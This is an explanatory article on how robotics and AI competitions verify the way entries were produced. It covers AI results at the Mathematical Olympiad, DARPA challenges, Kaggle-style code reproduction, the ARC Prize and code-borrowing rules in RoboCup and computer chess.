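# How robotics and AI competitions check the way an entry was built

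## What a contest result shows and what it leaves out

Competitions in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) are public tests in which a person or team, the entrant, submits a robot, program or model, the entry. An organiser sets the rules and ranks the entries on a common task. Many contests use outcome-only judging, in which the organiser ranks entries by their results alone. Process inspection is any check on how an entrant built an entry or how the entry reached its result. It is usually meant to detect disallowed assistance, which is help that the rules forbid, such as human control, leaked answers, undeclared code or barred data.

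### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. That came to 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Five students scored full marks, as Dawn (2025) reported.

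Different people marked Google's and OpenAI's proofs. Google gave its answers to the IMO's coordinators, who also mark the students' scripts. GDN Online described that year as the first of official coordination between the contest and some AI developers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the coordinators applied the same criteria as for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI did not enter, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and tested its model on the problems itself. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces OpenAI's account, which says that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and settled the marks by unanimous agreement.

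Both panels read only the finished proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quoted Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google's announcement ends with a similar caution that the IMO had confirmed the answers were complete and correct but had not reviewed the system, the processes or the underlying model.

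A student's 35 points are subject to many more checks on how they were earned. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) require contestants to work alone in an examination room for four and a half hours on each of two days, with writing and drawing instruments but no books, computers or communication devices. The annual regulations for 2026 also forbid two students from the same team to leave the room at the same time. Two coordinators and the team's leader agree on each mark under a scheme approved by the jury of team leaders, and disputes can go to that jury. Coordinators must refer any suspected irregularity to a higher level, and the jury must approve the chief invigilator's report on how the examinations went. Neither set of regulations contains a clause on AI entrants.

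In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped set and grade that year's problems called claims of "officially graded" AI solutions "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the responsible officials endorse. Employees of one AI company had taken laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders for marks on the spot. The volunteer wanted controlled tests, with parameters that an arbiter outside the companies would set and publish. The complaint about grading seems less damaging to Google, whose score the IMO president endorsed by name, than to anyone who got marks at the dinner. The demand for an outside arbiter applies to both Google and OpenAI, since the IMO could not vouch for either model's run.

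By the next summer, scores had risen and some test conditions had been made public. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse story published by GMA News, reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each announced a perfect result at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the test prohibited all human intervention and that the company had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Critics had wanted rules like these a year earlier. But the ban on intervention comes from an entrant's own statement, the IMO's published regulations do not contain it, and the story does not describe any means of enforcing it.

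The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence ran a separate track for AI models in August 2026. Under its rules (IOAI, 2026), preregistered organisations received three problems in each of two six-hour windows, and each set was released at the start of the matching student round. All solutions were scored in the same fixed environment, but each organisation ran its own model, so conditions were uniform only after a solution was submitted.

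### Four questions behind a score

A score doesn't show who or what did the work, what materials and resources were used, or how many attempts it took. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, made a similar point in July 2025 with a thought experiment reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. He imagined a team leader who changes the format of the exam while the students still write every solution. Tao argued that with such changes, a team that might not reliably reach bronze under standard conditions might reliably reach gold.

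A contest result may not show who did the work. The leader Tao describes might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form beforehand, or steer students away from dead ends. Something like the rewriting happened openly in 2024, when Google's earlier systems scored 28 points at the IMO. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and then translate the proofs back. A result also may not separate the model from its harness, the code that supplies the model's prompts, tools and files. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, usually inside a harness. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credited the 2026 result to a model called dots-note-3.0, the lightest of its family. A month later the company released a preview of that model. According to *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026), the perfect score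 belonged to a branch of the model inside an internal harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The public model includes neither the branch nor the harness.

It is harder for outsiders to see what materials went into an entry. Google disclosed that it had given its 2025 model a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, along with general hints on how to approach IMO questions. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that its model had trained on curated mathematical data but used no tools and looked up no documents during the test. Readers can compare these statements but cannot check them without provenance, the documented origin of an entry's code, data, model weights and results. The particular worry with language models is contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data or in material it can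 reach during the test. Using new problems largely prevents contamination through training data. The 2026 timetable still left some risk of contamination during the test, because 666 contestants had already seen the problems by the time the companies received them.

Resources here are mainly time and computation. The 2024 systems took two to three days. The 2025 Gemini model kept to the students' four and a half hours, but it explored many possible solutions in parallel. Tao illustrated this kind of advantage with a machine in which months or years pass for the students while only an afternoon passes in the hall. When the testing site MathArena tried publicly available models on the 2025 problems, each model generated 32 candidates for every answer and picked one by judging them in a knockout. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,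 estimates that this multiplied the computation ten to a hundred times.

Whether a model is reported to have solved a problem can depend on how attempts are counted. Riehl wrote that the public models in MathArena's test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced no completely correct solution. Epoch AI wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the problems, counting the best of four attempts. The two accounts probably differ because they counted attempts differently. The team leader in Tao's example can go further by submitting only the best of six students' solutions, or by withdrawing the team unannounced if no solution is good enough. An unannounced withdrawal is troublesome because it leaves no trace in the published results. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

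*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another, since almost any high-school student given nearly all of these advantages would still score about zero. This seems right as an answer to anyone who doubts that the machines can do olympiad mathematics, but it is less help to an organiser who must compare entries to award a prize.

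### What a score does to the odds

The limits of a score as evidence can be worked out with odds. Suppose an organiser is weighing two explanations of a result, honest work and disallowed assistance. Any new piece of evidence changes the odds between them by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence under honest work ÷ chance of the evidence under disallowed assistance)

If a gold-level score is equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds, however impressive it is. Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other can change them, and that is nearly always evidence about how the work was done. The table illustrates this with made-up figures. Each row starts again from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honest work.

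| Evidence | Chance under honest work | Chance under disallowed assistance | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gold-level score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9 to 1 |
| The entrant's signed statement that nobody helped | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10 to 1 |
| The organiser reruns the entry on new problems and it scores as well as before | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 to 1 |
| The same rerun, and the score collapses | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |

The signed statement is weak evidence of how an entry was built, because a cheat would sign it almost as readily as anyone else. This is true of every entrant's assurance, including Xiaohongshu's, and is no reason to suspect a particular company. A rerun is much stronger evidence because outside help is difficult to repeat on demand. A trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt, is somewhere between the two in strength, depending on who kept the record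 and whether the entrant could have edited it.

The assumption of equal chances will not always hold. If honest entrants reach a perfect score one time in twenty and assisted ones reach it half the time, a perfect score cuts the odds that an entrant was honest from 9 to 1 to slightly worse than even. A real breakthrough would produce the same score, so an organiser who disqualified entries for a perfect score alone would sometimes throw out the best one. The pattern of marks can also provide weak evidence. Both companies' models failed on problem 6 in 2025, and an entrant with the official solutions would be unlikely to miss it. That is evidence against a leak of the full answers, but not against hints, extra computation or discarded attempts.

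### When the outcome is enough

Some results can be verified without inspecting how they were produced. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by strict rules from what came before. Scientific American reported that the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six 2025 problems. Those proofs are correct whoever or whatever found them, so a mathematician who only wants the theorem does not need to check how they were found. The same applies to a Lean proof that answers a research question, like those in First Proof, a 2026 test of AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished problems.

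The checker guarantees that the proof matches the formal statement, but somebody has to write that statement. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) posted Lean versions of the problems and argued that AI developers who reported formal results without using a common version would deserve criticism for evading comparison. All five non-geometry problems that year asked the solver to determine something as well as prove it, so a formal version that already contained the answer would have been easier. A badly written statement can also lead to an unearned pass, in which the grader accepts an attempt that has not properly solved the intended task.

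A valid proof also doesn't show that an AI found it unaided, since Lean would accept the same text if a person had typed it. Checking whether a proof, or a robot's run across the course, meets the standard is different from inferring a capability, which means predicting what the system will do on the next task without its makers at hand. That prediction depends on the answers to all four questions above. For some entries, the product is valuable only for its capability. In Kaggle's PetFinder contest, the winning team had hidden test answers in its code, so the score overstated how well the program would do on any other animals.

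Even when an entry is produced honestly, its result does not settle what the system can do. Epoch AI accepted the 2025 scores as reported but concluded that they revealed little about new abilities. On a difficulty scale maintained by the US team coach Evan Chen, the five solved problems rated 25 or lower and the unsolved one rated 50, while Google's specialised system had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The new models had mainly shown reliability, by producing five proofs without logical gaps in a single submission. Outsiders can add to such evidence by repeating the test. GMA News reported that the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 questions to four leading models and said that all four scored 42. This makes the ability look widespread, whatever one thinks of any single company's entry, although GMA News did not report who graded the answers.

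### Other contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, has run prize challenges since 2004, including driverless races across the desert and disaster-response courses for robots. On a physical course, what a result shows about a machine depends largely on whether a person is steering it, secretly or openly.

Kaggle, a website that Google owns, hosts contests in which entrants write programs to predict answers from data. It usually scores the programs on a held-out test set, which is problems or data withheld from entrants, so the value of a ranking depends on how well the organiser keeps that set secret.

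RoboCup is an annual international tournament, begun in 1997, in which robots play football and attempt rescue and household tasks. Teams often build on one another's published code, so it is hard to tell how much of a winning entry is the winner's own work.

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of models or agents by score, often updated continuously. In June 2026, LLM Stats' leaderboard for the 2025 Olympiad problems, *IMO 2025* (2026), listed only one model, with a self-reported score of 35 points, and no verified results.

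## Papers, code, notebooks and interviews that entrants must provide

Many organisers require entrants to write a technical paper, release source code, keep a notebook or sit an interview with judges. These requirements differ in what the organiser receives, when it arrives, who may see it and whether anyone tests it. Testing matters most for checking how an entry was built, because a cheat can write a false paper almost as easily as sign a false statement. Organisers also had other reasons for many of these requirements, such as spreading new methods or giving a sponsor a program it could use, which helps explain why the requirements often do not show who did the work.

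### DARPA's technical papers and site visits

DARPA's first driverless race, in March 2004, had a $1 million prize for the fastest vehicle to drive itself from the Los Angeles area to Las Vegas in ten hours or less. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* required each team to submit a paper describing its vehicle by October 2003, and only teams whose papers DARPA accepted could take part. Reviewers checked the design against the rules and judged whether it was technically competent. They promised an answer within 14 days, and a team whose paper was rejected could resubmit until the deadline.

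Because DARPA read the designs in advance, it could turn away a vehicle that might win without the technical achievement it was seeking. One example in the rules is an extremely large vehicle that drives in a straight line and climbs over or breaks through everything in its path. Such a vehicle might have recorded a good time, but DARPA wanted vehicles that could sense obstacles and deal with them intelligently. The chief judge could also change the rules at any point to exclude an approach that pursued the prize without that achievement.

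Once its paper was accepted, a team also had to report any change of approach at least 14 days before the qualifying inspection, and DARPA would disqualify a vehicle that differed substantially from its approved description. This works better for hardware than for software. An inspector can check the vehicle for the sensors listed in the paper, but the rules treated new or improved code as a minor change, and the application did not include source code.

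For the second race, in 2005, DARPA visited teams to see their vehicles. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) records that 195 teams applied and 136 sent in a five-minute video, each scored by at least two technical staff. In May 2005 pairs of officials visited 118 teams for two and a half hours each. They watched every vehicle make three runs over a standard course of about 200 metres, with turns and obstacles, and assessed how the team managed its people and resources. The visits took roughly 590 hours of officials' time on site, not counting travel or a second round for nine reserve teams. DARPA used the visits to choose 43 semi-finalists.

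A team can edit a video or send the best of twenty filmed attempts, but it is much harder to hide failures from two officials standing beside the course. DARPA reported that the visit results correlated well with performance in the later qualifying event and in the race, so the visits seem to have been good at finding vehicles that worked. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile race route, while the best vehicle in 2004 had managed about seven miles. The visits were not designed to find out who had written the software, and a team that had secretly bought its navigation code would have driven the same three runs. DARPA relied on the teams' own certification that they had followed the rule against charging expenses to government contracts.

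The Urban Challenge of 2007, in which vehicles had to drive among traffic, used the same sequence. DARPA cut 89 applicants to 35 semi-finalists using papers, videos and tests at the teams' sites. PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge* describes the visit to a Princeton University team. The team laid out a loop to DARPA's specifications on a company campus, with three right-angle turns and a four-way stop, and officials tested whether the car kept its lane, passed parked vehicles and gave way correctly. The car did well enough in July to earn a place in the semi-finals. Three months later, it arrived at the qualifying event with faulty brakes, passed the basic emergency-stop test minutes before the time limit, and did not reach the final.

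DARPA published the teams' papers but did not vouch for them. SciAutonics' *Technical Paper for DARPA Grand Challenge* carries a notice that DARPA and the Department of Defense "cannot guarantee the accuracy or reliability of the information" in it. Austin Robot Technology's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* (2007) has a similar notice. The report also describes the team's progress as of May and its plan for meeting the remaining goals by October, so part of it is about a vehicle the team had yet to finish. Publication was meant to help teams and other roboticists learn from one another, and an unfinished account can do that, though it is a poor record of how the finished entry was built.

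### Code from the winners of data contests

In a data contest the entry is software, so an organiser can ask for the code as well as a description of it. DrivenData, which hosts such contests, ran one in which entrants wrote programs to recognise individual beluga whales from photographs. Under the contest's rules, DrivenData pays a winner only after receiving the solution's code and documentation, including a description of the computing resources the code needs. The code must reproduce the winning results closely enough and make predictions on new data "with and without retraining". If the documents do not arrive within 15 days, DrivenData may give the prize to someone else. A later DrivenData contest has the same documentation and licence requirements.

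Retraining a model checks more than running it again. Running it again shows only that its weights, the numbers stored in the model file, produce the submitted predictions, not how the entrant arrived at those weights. Retraining starts from the declared code and data, so if it produces a much weaker model, the entrant has probably left something out of the declaration. DrivenData has retrained winning models itself in at least one contest before settling the final ranking. Even a successful retraining doesn't show who wrote the code, because a copied program retrains just as well as an original one.

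DrivenData's documentation has to follow a template, and such forms are common in data contests. A competitor's copy of one, Barbadillo's *Winning model documentation*, includes questions about the entrant's background, the time spent on the contest and the most important features of the data. Teams must also say who did what. This answer about authorship is the one the organiser is least able to check, because rerunning the code doesn't show which team member wrote it.

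Organisers differ over how many entrants must hand over code, and how soon. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* requires it from everyone in the top ten, not just the winners. Under AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for a 2021 contest in which programs played the computer game NetHack, entrants submitted their code repository as their entry. The FREUID Challenge's *Reproducibility package* sets out the most detailed scheme, for a 2026 Kaggle contest to detect fraudulent identity documents.

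| Organiser | Who hands over code | When | How the organiser can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivenData | Prize winners | Within 15 days of notice | Examines the code, which must reproduce the result |
| Zindi | The top ten | Within 48 hours of a request | Verifies the code of the top three in contests with prizes |
| FREUID Challenge | Every team that wants a prize | By the final deadline, with a freeze two days earlier | Reruns the program offline and reads the history of changes |
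| AIcrowd | Every entrant | On entering | Has the code, data and software specifications needed to run the entry |

An entrant who hands over a program two weeks after the contest has had time to tidy it, so the released code may not be the code that ran. To address this, Bias Variance Labs, another contest organiser, requires winners' code to reproduce their leaderboard scores. A match is reassuring, though a different program could produce the same score.

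The FREUID organisers required each team to put its solution in a public repository by 13 July 2026, when they released the private test images, two days before the final deadline. After that date, a team could run its model on the new images but could not change the model's weights, design or training code. Each team also supplied a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The organisers ran it without a network connection and checked its output against the team's Kaggle submission. Without this check, a team could have spent the two days labelling the images by hand and submitted those labels, which the container would not reproduce unless somebody had put them in it.

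The organisers check the freeze by reading the repository's history of changes, but this check could miss a change to the weights. The weights may be stored inside the container or in a separate folder, and teams could still update the packaging after the freeze, so a team that swapped its weights on 14 July might leave no trace in the code's history. Requiring a digital fingerprint of the weights file before the images went out would have let the organisers detect a swap with little effort, but the published requirements do not include one. The team captain must sign a statement that the entry complies with the rules.

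Rerunning a program on the same test also can't expose answers hidden in its code. The PetFinder winners' code contained such answers and would have earned the same score on every rerun. Somebody has to read the code or run it on fresh data to catch that kind of cheating.

### The ARC Prize's open-source condition

The ARC Prize is an annual contest, run by a nonprofit foundation through Kaggle, in which programs solve puzzles that are meant to be new to them. Its organisers want to spread new methods, so they make openness a condition of winning. For 2026, entrants must release all the code and methods they wrote themselves under a licence that lets anybody reuse them without conditions. Components from other people need only an ordinary open-source licence. The condition applies to all three tracks, including the one for papers.

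At least one team has missed out on a prize because of this condition. In the 2024 contest, a team called MindsAI had the highest score on the private puzzles, 55.5%, but was ineligible because it chose not to publish its solution. First prize went to a team that scored 53.5% and did publish.

In 2025 ARC Prize changed its rules so that entrants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores, and the 2026 rules keep this order. This stops a team from waiting for its score and then publishing only if the prize is worth more than keeping its method secret. It also makes it harder to withdraw a poor result unnoticed, because the solution is already public when the score arrives.

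*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions under the 2025 rules. The top score was 24% on a harder set of puzzles, and every winning solution is public. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported that a year later the best score on the same benchmark had risen to 91.25%, four teams had passed 85%, and all the winning solutions were open source and could run offline. Openness may have contributed to this progress, since each year's entrants can start from the previous year's winning solutions. AI models in general also improved enormously over the same twelve months, so the effect of openness can't be determined from the scores alone.

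The ARC arrangement is a stronger check on how an entry was built than a release of code after the event. Entries run as notebooks on Kaggle with no internet access, so the organiser already holds the program that earned the score and can compare it with what the team publishes. Anyone else can then read and run the program. What must still be taken on trust is mostly the existing work that the entrant builds on. For example, a team may use a published language model whose developer has never disclosed the training data, so the open code shows only the last part of how the entry was made. *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier contest, includes a complaint that the rules were unclear about models with public weights but no public source.

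The organisers have also tried paying for an account of the method. An early version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page for 2026 offered $425,000 for the top score, on condition that the winner met the open-source requirements, sat an interview and had used an acceptable type of solution. The current version has no such interview. It offers a grand prize of $275,000 for the best write-up, which judges mark from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria, and a first prize of $75,000 for the score. Within seven days of the deadline, entrants must attach everything they built. The write-up is still the entrant's own account, but here judges can check it against the code.

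### How student contests test authorship

In student robotics, the usual suspicion is that an adult built the robot. Organisers rely on records of the design and on questioning the students, because running the robot again wouldn't show who built it.

RoboCupJunior, the branch of RoboCup for school students, combines several such checks. In its draft soccer rules for 2026, RoboCupJunior (2025) requires every team member to have a defined technical role, such as mechanical design or software, and to be able to explain it to judges. Teams also produce a poster, a technical video and a list of major components that records each one's supplier and price, whether it is new or reused, and whether it came from a kit. These judged categories make up a large part of the overall ranking at the international tournament, so a team with an excellent robot that it can't explain will lose points even if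 nobody proves that it cheated.

The list of parts seems a particularly good idea because it reveals a bought kit and an inspector can check it against the robot. Code is harder to trace. Students may use other people's code if they credit it, but they should not use someone else's complete solution. Some of RoboCup's adult leagues similarly require teams to declare what they have borrowed. The organisers share teams' documentation on GitHub after submission, so later entrants can learn from it and rivals can spot their own work in it.

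RoboCupJunior's rules describe help from mentors, parents, sponsors and the internet as a core part of how teams learn, and forbid only help that "does the work of competing for the team". To judge this, the rules suggest checking whether students can explain what their robot's components do and how they work. The limits are stricter at the venue, where only team members may enter the competition areas for rounds and interviews, and mentors must not interfere with the robots or the judging. Teams there may not get outside help through long phone calls, video calls or remote control of a computer, but a team that is stuck may ask other teams or the organisers for help.

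An interview of this kind tests understanding, which is only loosely connected to authorship. Even a good interview can show at most that a student could have done the work. A student who has studied a mentor's design for a month may explain it fluently, while another who did all the wiring may freeze in front of a judge or have to answer in a second language. A judge will learn somewhat more by asking why the team rejected an earlier design, or by asking a student to change the robot's behaviour on the spot, than by listening to a prepared talk.

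VEX and FIRST, two large families of student robotics contests that began in the United States, also use design records and interviews. VEX teams keep an engineering notebook, in which students log their ideas, tests and failures over the season. Unlike a paper written at the end, the notebook lets a judge pick any page and ask a student what happened that week. VEX contests are student-centred, so adults may teach, but students must design, build and program the robot. In FIRST's main high-school contest, mentors may work on the robot alongside students. If an interview showed that a mentor had helped design the robot, that would be a problem in a VEX contest but normal in the FIRST one.

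Older students face similar checks. Under its 2020 rules, the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition's design contest includes a written report in a mandatory format, an oral presentation and an examination of the vehicle (IGVC, 2019). The same judges see all three, so they can look for contradictions between them.

Generative AI makes the notebook and the interview less informative. A language model can write a season of plausible notebook entries, including failures, in a few minutes, and can coach a student to explain code that the model wrote. RoboCupJunior's general rules for 2026 have no clause on generative AI. A judge would have to rely on the clauses about crediting outside code and about help that does the team's work, and it isn't obvious how either applies to a program that a student wrote by chatting with a model.

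ML Marathon, a university machine-learning contest, describes coding agents as "allowed and expected" in its *Code of Conduct & Rules*, provided that entrants verify what a model produces and state in their write-up which tools they used and for which parts of the work. This is probably better than an unenforceable ban, because it gives honest students a clear way to comply and removes most of the reason to lie. The organiser still can't tell whether the list of tools is complete, so the rule works more as a norm than as a check.

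### Commercial secrecy

The usual objection to making entrants publish their methods is that it drives away companies, which may have the best entries and the most to lose by publishing them. Teams do sometimes give up prize money to keep their methods private, as MindsAI did. *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI* argues that a prize that requires publication measures how good open-source AI is and can't show whether any AI at all could solve the puzzles.

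That criticism is fair as far as it concerns the prize. The number of teams that entered the ARC Prize in 2025 doesn't disprove it, because that number doesn't include those who stayed away. The ban on internet access also excludes commercial models that run only on their owners' servers, so dropping the open-source condition would not be enough to bring those models in. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that one reason for the ban is to stop the secret puzzles from leaking.

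ARC Prize maintains a verified leaderboard for leading models, separate from the contest that awards prizes to open solutions. Readers can therefore see what closed systems can do without the organiser having to pay for them. Faisal reported that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the foundation's newest benchmark with a special test setup, while the best entry in the open contest reached 72.56%. The foundation also offers prizes to encourage earlier publication. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, which closed in early November, teams that released their solutions by the end of June or the end of September could compete for $37,500 at each date.

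Confidential review is another way to accommodate companies. In 2004 DARPA treated every technical paper as the team's property until the race was over. It then published the papers but withheld any attachment that a team had marked as proprietary, and it claimed no rights over anyone's inventions. This let reviewers see details that competitors never would. But outsiders have to trust the reviewers, who may be few and busy, whereas thousands of people can examine a published program. Not all later DARPA contests made the same choice. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, required open-source release.

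Organisers can also limit disclosure to winners. Depending on the contest, DrivenData's rules may require winners to release their code to everyone, grant the sponsor a permanent right to use it, or transfer ownership. Companies often find the second option easiest to accept, because they keep the code and can still sell it. Zindi's standard terms assign copyright in the top three solutions to Zindi, which might put off a company more than open publication would. DrivenData lets entrants decline to be winners within a week of the deadline and forfeit the prize, but it reserves the right to disqualify anyone who does so.

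Requiring disclosure only from winners takes little work and concentrates checking on the entries that receive prize money, but nobody inspects the entries just below them. This hardly matters if the only purpose is to award a prize. However, many entrants care more about the published ranking, and a company can advertise fourth place on a leaderboard without anyone having seen its code. Zindi partly addresses this by requiring code from the whole top ten within 48 hours, which leaves little time to replace a program that broke the rules with one that follows them.

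## Tracing borrowed code in robot soccer and computer chess

An organiser that has an entry's code can compare it with other people's code and estimate how much the entrant wrote. The organiser's response depends on the contest's rules about borrowing. RoboCup teams may build on a rival's software if they declare it and add something of their own. The World Computer Chess Championship required original programs, and in 2011 its organiser stripped the program Rybka of four titles for breaking that rule.

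### What RoboCup teams may borrow

In RoboCup's Standard Platform League, every team played soccer with the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, and could not modify its hardware, so differences in play came almost entirely from software. In a draft rule book for the 2025 season, RoboCup (2024) lets teams use each other's code if they cite the source, but also requires every team to contribute to the league.

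Under Appendix A.1, a team must have made at least one novel contribution to its soccer software in the last three years, and must use it in every competition game. The contribution can be publishable research on a "game critical module", such as ball detection, walking or localisation (working out where the robot is on the field), or a complete replacement of such a module with original software of similar scale and quality. Copying a module from elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does retraining another team's released model on new data. Hand-written soccer behaviours don't count either, although a robot can't play without them.

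Under the test, a team can't qualify by downloading the champion's program and changing the tactics. But the test doesn't limit how much a team can borrow, so a team that writes an excellent ball detector and takes everything else from a rival can pass. This seems sensible for a research league, since the committee can judge one piece of work without deciding who wrote each line of a very large program.

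Appendix A.7 requires every team to publish code after the tournament, under a licence that lets other RoboCup participants use it. The league prefers the full source code of the program that ran in the team's last game. If a team can't release that, for example for legal reasons, it must at least publish the code for its novel contribution. A team that misses the deadline receives a qualification penalty, which rules out pre-qualification for the following year and counts against its applications for three years.

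The deadline in 2025 was 15 October. A mailing-list index from RoboCup (2025) lists release announcements from four teams between 15 and 17 October. Dutch Nao Team followed in December, apologising for an oversight during its move to a new robot. It labelled the exact version it had used at the tournament, which is valuable for provenance. By contrast, Laue and a colleague, in their notices for the team B-Human's 2021 and 2022 releases, described "a cleaned-up version" of the competition system.

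Rivals can look for their own work in a team's program once it is published, but that happens only after the trophies have been awarded. Under the draft rules, only the RoboCup Federation's Board of Trustees could disqualify a team for deliberately misleading the committee about the novelty of its work. The disqualification would not normally apply to past games unless a majority of team leaders voted for that.

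### Declarations by teams that used B-Human's code

B-Human is a joint team of the University of Bremen and DFKI, a German research centre that describes the team as a twelve-time world champion. B-Human's *Software Survey 2026* (2026) reports that at least 35 RoboCup teams have used the team's framework or parts of its code over 17 years. WisTex United, one of those teams, says the release contains about 150,000 lines.

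Some teams borrow very little. In March 2023 the team HULKs told the other teams that it would use a single file from B-Human, containing the weights of a neural network for detecting robots (Schmidt, 2023, *Announcement of Code Usage*). A comparison of program text could easily miss this kind of borrowing, because a team can write its own code to load the file.

Other teams keep much of the B-Human system. Suriani's *SPQR Team announce B-Human 2021 code usage* reports that the SPQR team's 2023 software took walking, simulation, whistle recognition and calibration from B-Human. SPQR wrote its own ball and robot perception, team coordination and behaviours, and modified B-Human's code for sharing data among the robots. St-Pierre's *Naova code usage for German Open 2024* lists the team Naova's own walk controller, strategies and behaviour, and adds that a replacement for the ball perception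 was not ready. Both teams cited the terms of B-Human's licence, which gave them a reason besides the league's rules to declare the code they used.

WisTex United's 2025 declaration tested the contribution rule. According to Labiosa, in *BHumanCode Usage WisTex United*, the team kept B-Human's modules for perception, localisation, movement and communication, and called its own program "derived software". As its contribution, it replaced B-Human's high-level behaviours with ones trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The league doesn't accept hand-written behaviours as a contribution, so the team's case depended on how it had produced the new ones. Counting lines of code would not have shown this, since most of the program was still B-Human's.

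### The rules for 2026

In the Humanoid League, a separate RoboCup league whose teams could build their own robots, it was harder to tell which teams were using others' code or hardware. An undated proposal on the league's forum, *[Discussion] Announcement of code and hardware usage*, complained that neither the technical committee nor the teams had a clear view of this. It would have required teams to declare borrowed code separately for each part of their software and to state their own changes. Teams would also have had to declare robots or major components that they had bought or rebuilt from another team's open design. A team that adopted someone else's software after its application had been approved would have had to email the whole league. The proposed penalties ranged from lower scores on future applications to disqualification for building major parts on undeclared code.

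The Humanoid League and the Standard Platform League merged into the Humanoid Soccer League, which held its first competition in Incheon, South Korea, in summer 2026. RoboCup's *Call for Participation* for that event includes many of the proposal's software requirements. Applicants fill in a form about walking, vision, localisation, behaviour and communication. If they use another team's code, they must name the team, the competition and the year, and should describe how they adapted it. A first plagiarism offence brings a two-year ban for the team and its members. The call omits the proposed duty to announce software adopted later, and its hardware form covers motors, sensors and materials but not the source of a robot's design.

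Two members of the technical committee and two other applicant teams review each application, and the league publishes the material of every team that qualifies. This check takes little effort, and a rival that has spent years on a walking engine is more likely than a busy official to recognise it in another team's description. But the call has no equivalent of Appendix A.7. Applicants state whether their software is open source and where to find it, and may answer "partially".

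The published forms vary in detail. Hamburg Bit-Bots' *Software Survey 2026* (2026) traces the team's walking to Rhoban, a mathematical library to NimbRo and its goalkeeper's behaviour to B-Human. BigHeroX's *Software Survey 2026* (2026) states that the team adapted the Hamburg team's framework, including its decision layer. Some of B-Human's goalkeeping may therefore have reached BigHeroX through the Hamburg team's code, and a team that names only its immediate source may not know what else it has inherited. Invic's *Software Survey 2026* (2026) acknowledges in one answer that the team built its system on the B-Human framework, but lists only B-Human's simulator where it should name every reused component, so someone compiling only the component lists would miss the framework.

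Shared code can also come from a manufacturer. Inha-United (2026) built its software on a demonstration program from Booster Robotics, which makes robots that several teams now use. B-Human developed its robots' walking from Booster's open training software. Two teams' software may therefore have a good deal in common even if neither team has seen the other's code.

RoboCup's 2D simulation league has stronger powers of inspection. Its teams of eleven simulated players don't differ in hardware, and new teams commonly start from an existing base program. In its call for 2026, RoboCup requires each team to submit a paper that names its base code and explains how its own program differs. This applies even when people bring their own code to a new team. A team that uses outside code or ideas without crediting them faces a ban for that year and the next. If committee members see suspicious behaviour,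 they may inspect the source code and the binaries (the compiled programs).

Applicants also submit recordings of matches against two of the previous year's top four teams, to show that their program is competitive. Those teams' binaries are available to download and could be more useful than the recordings for catching plagiarism, because a committee can run an old champion and a new entry in the same situations and compare their behavior. Similar behavior would only justify a closer look, as the computer-chess community had already found.

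### The originality rule in computer chess

The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) runs the World Computer Chess Championship. Most of what follows comes from *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues. The paper is an account by a party to the dispute, since its authors include David Levy, the ICGA's president, and Jaap van den Herik, who directed the tournaments in question.

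The ICGA's Tournament Rule 2 began: "Each program must be the original work of the entering developers." Teams whose code included or derived from other people's game-playing code had to name its authors or source on their entry form. The tournament director could exclude a close derivative, such as a program that played nearly all the same moves as the original, and could demand a listing of the code.

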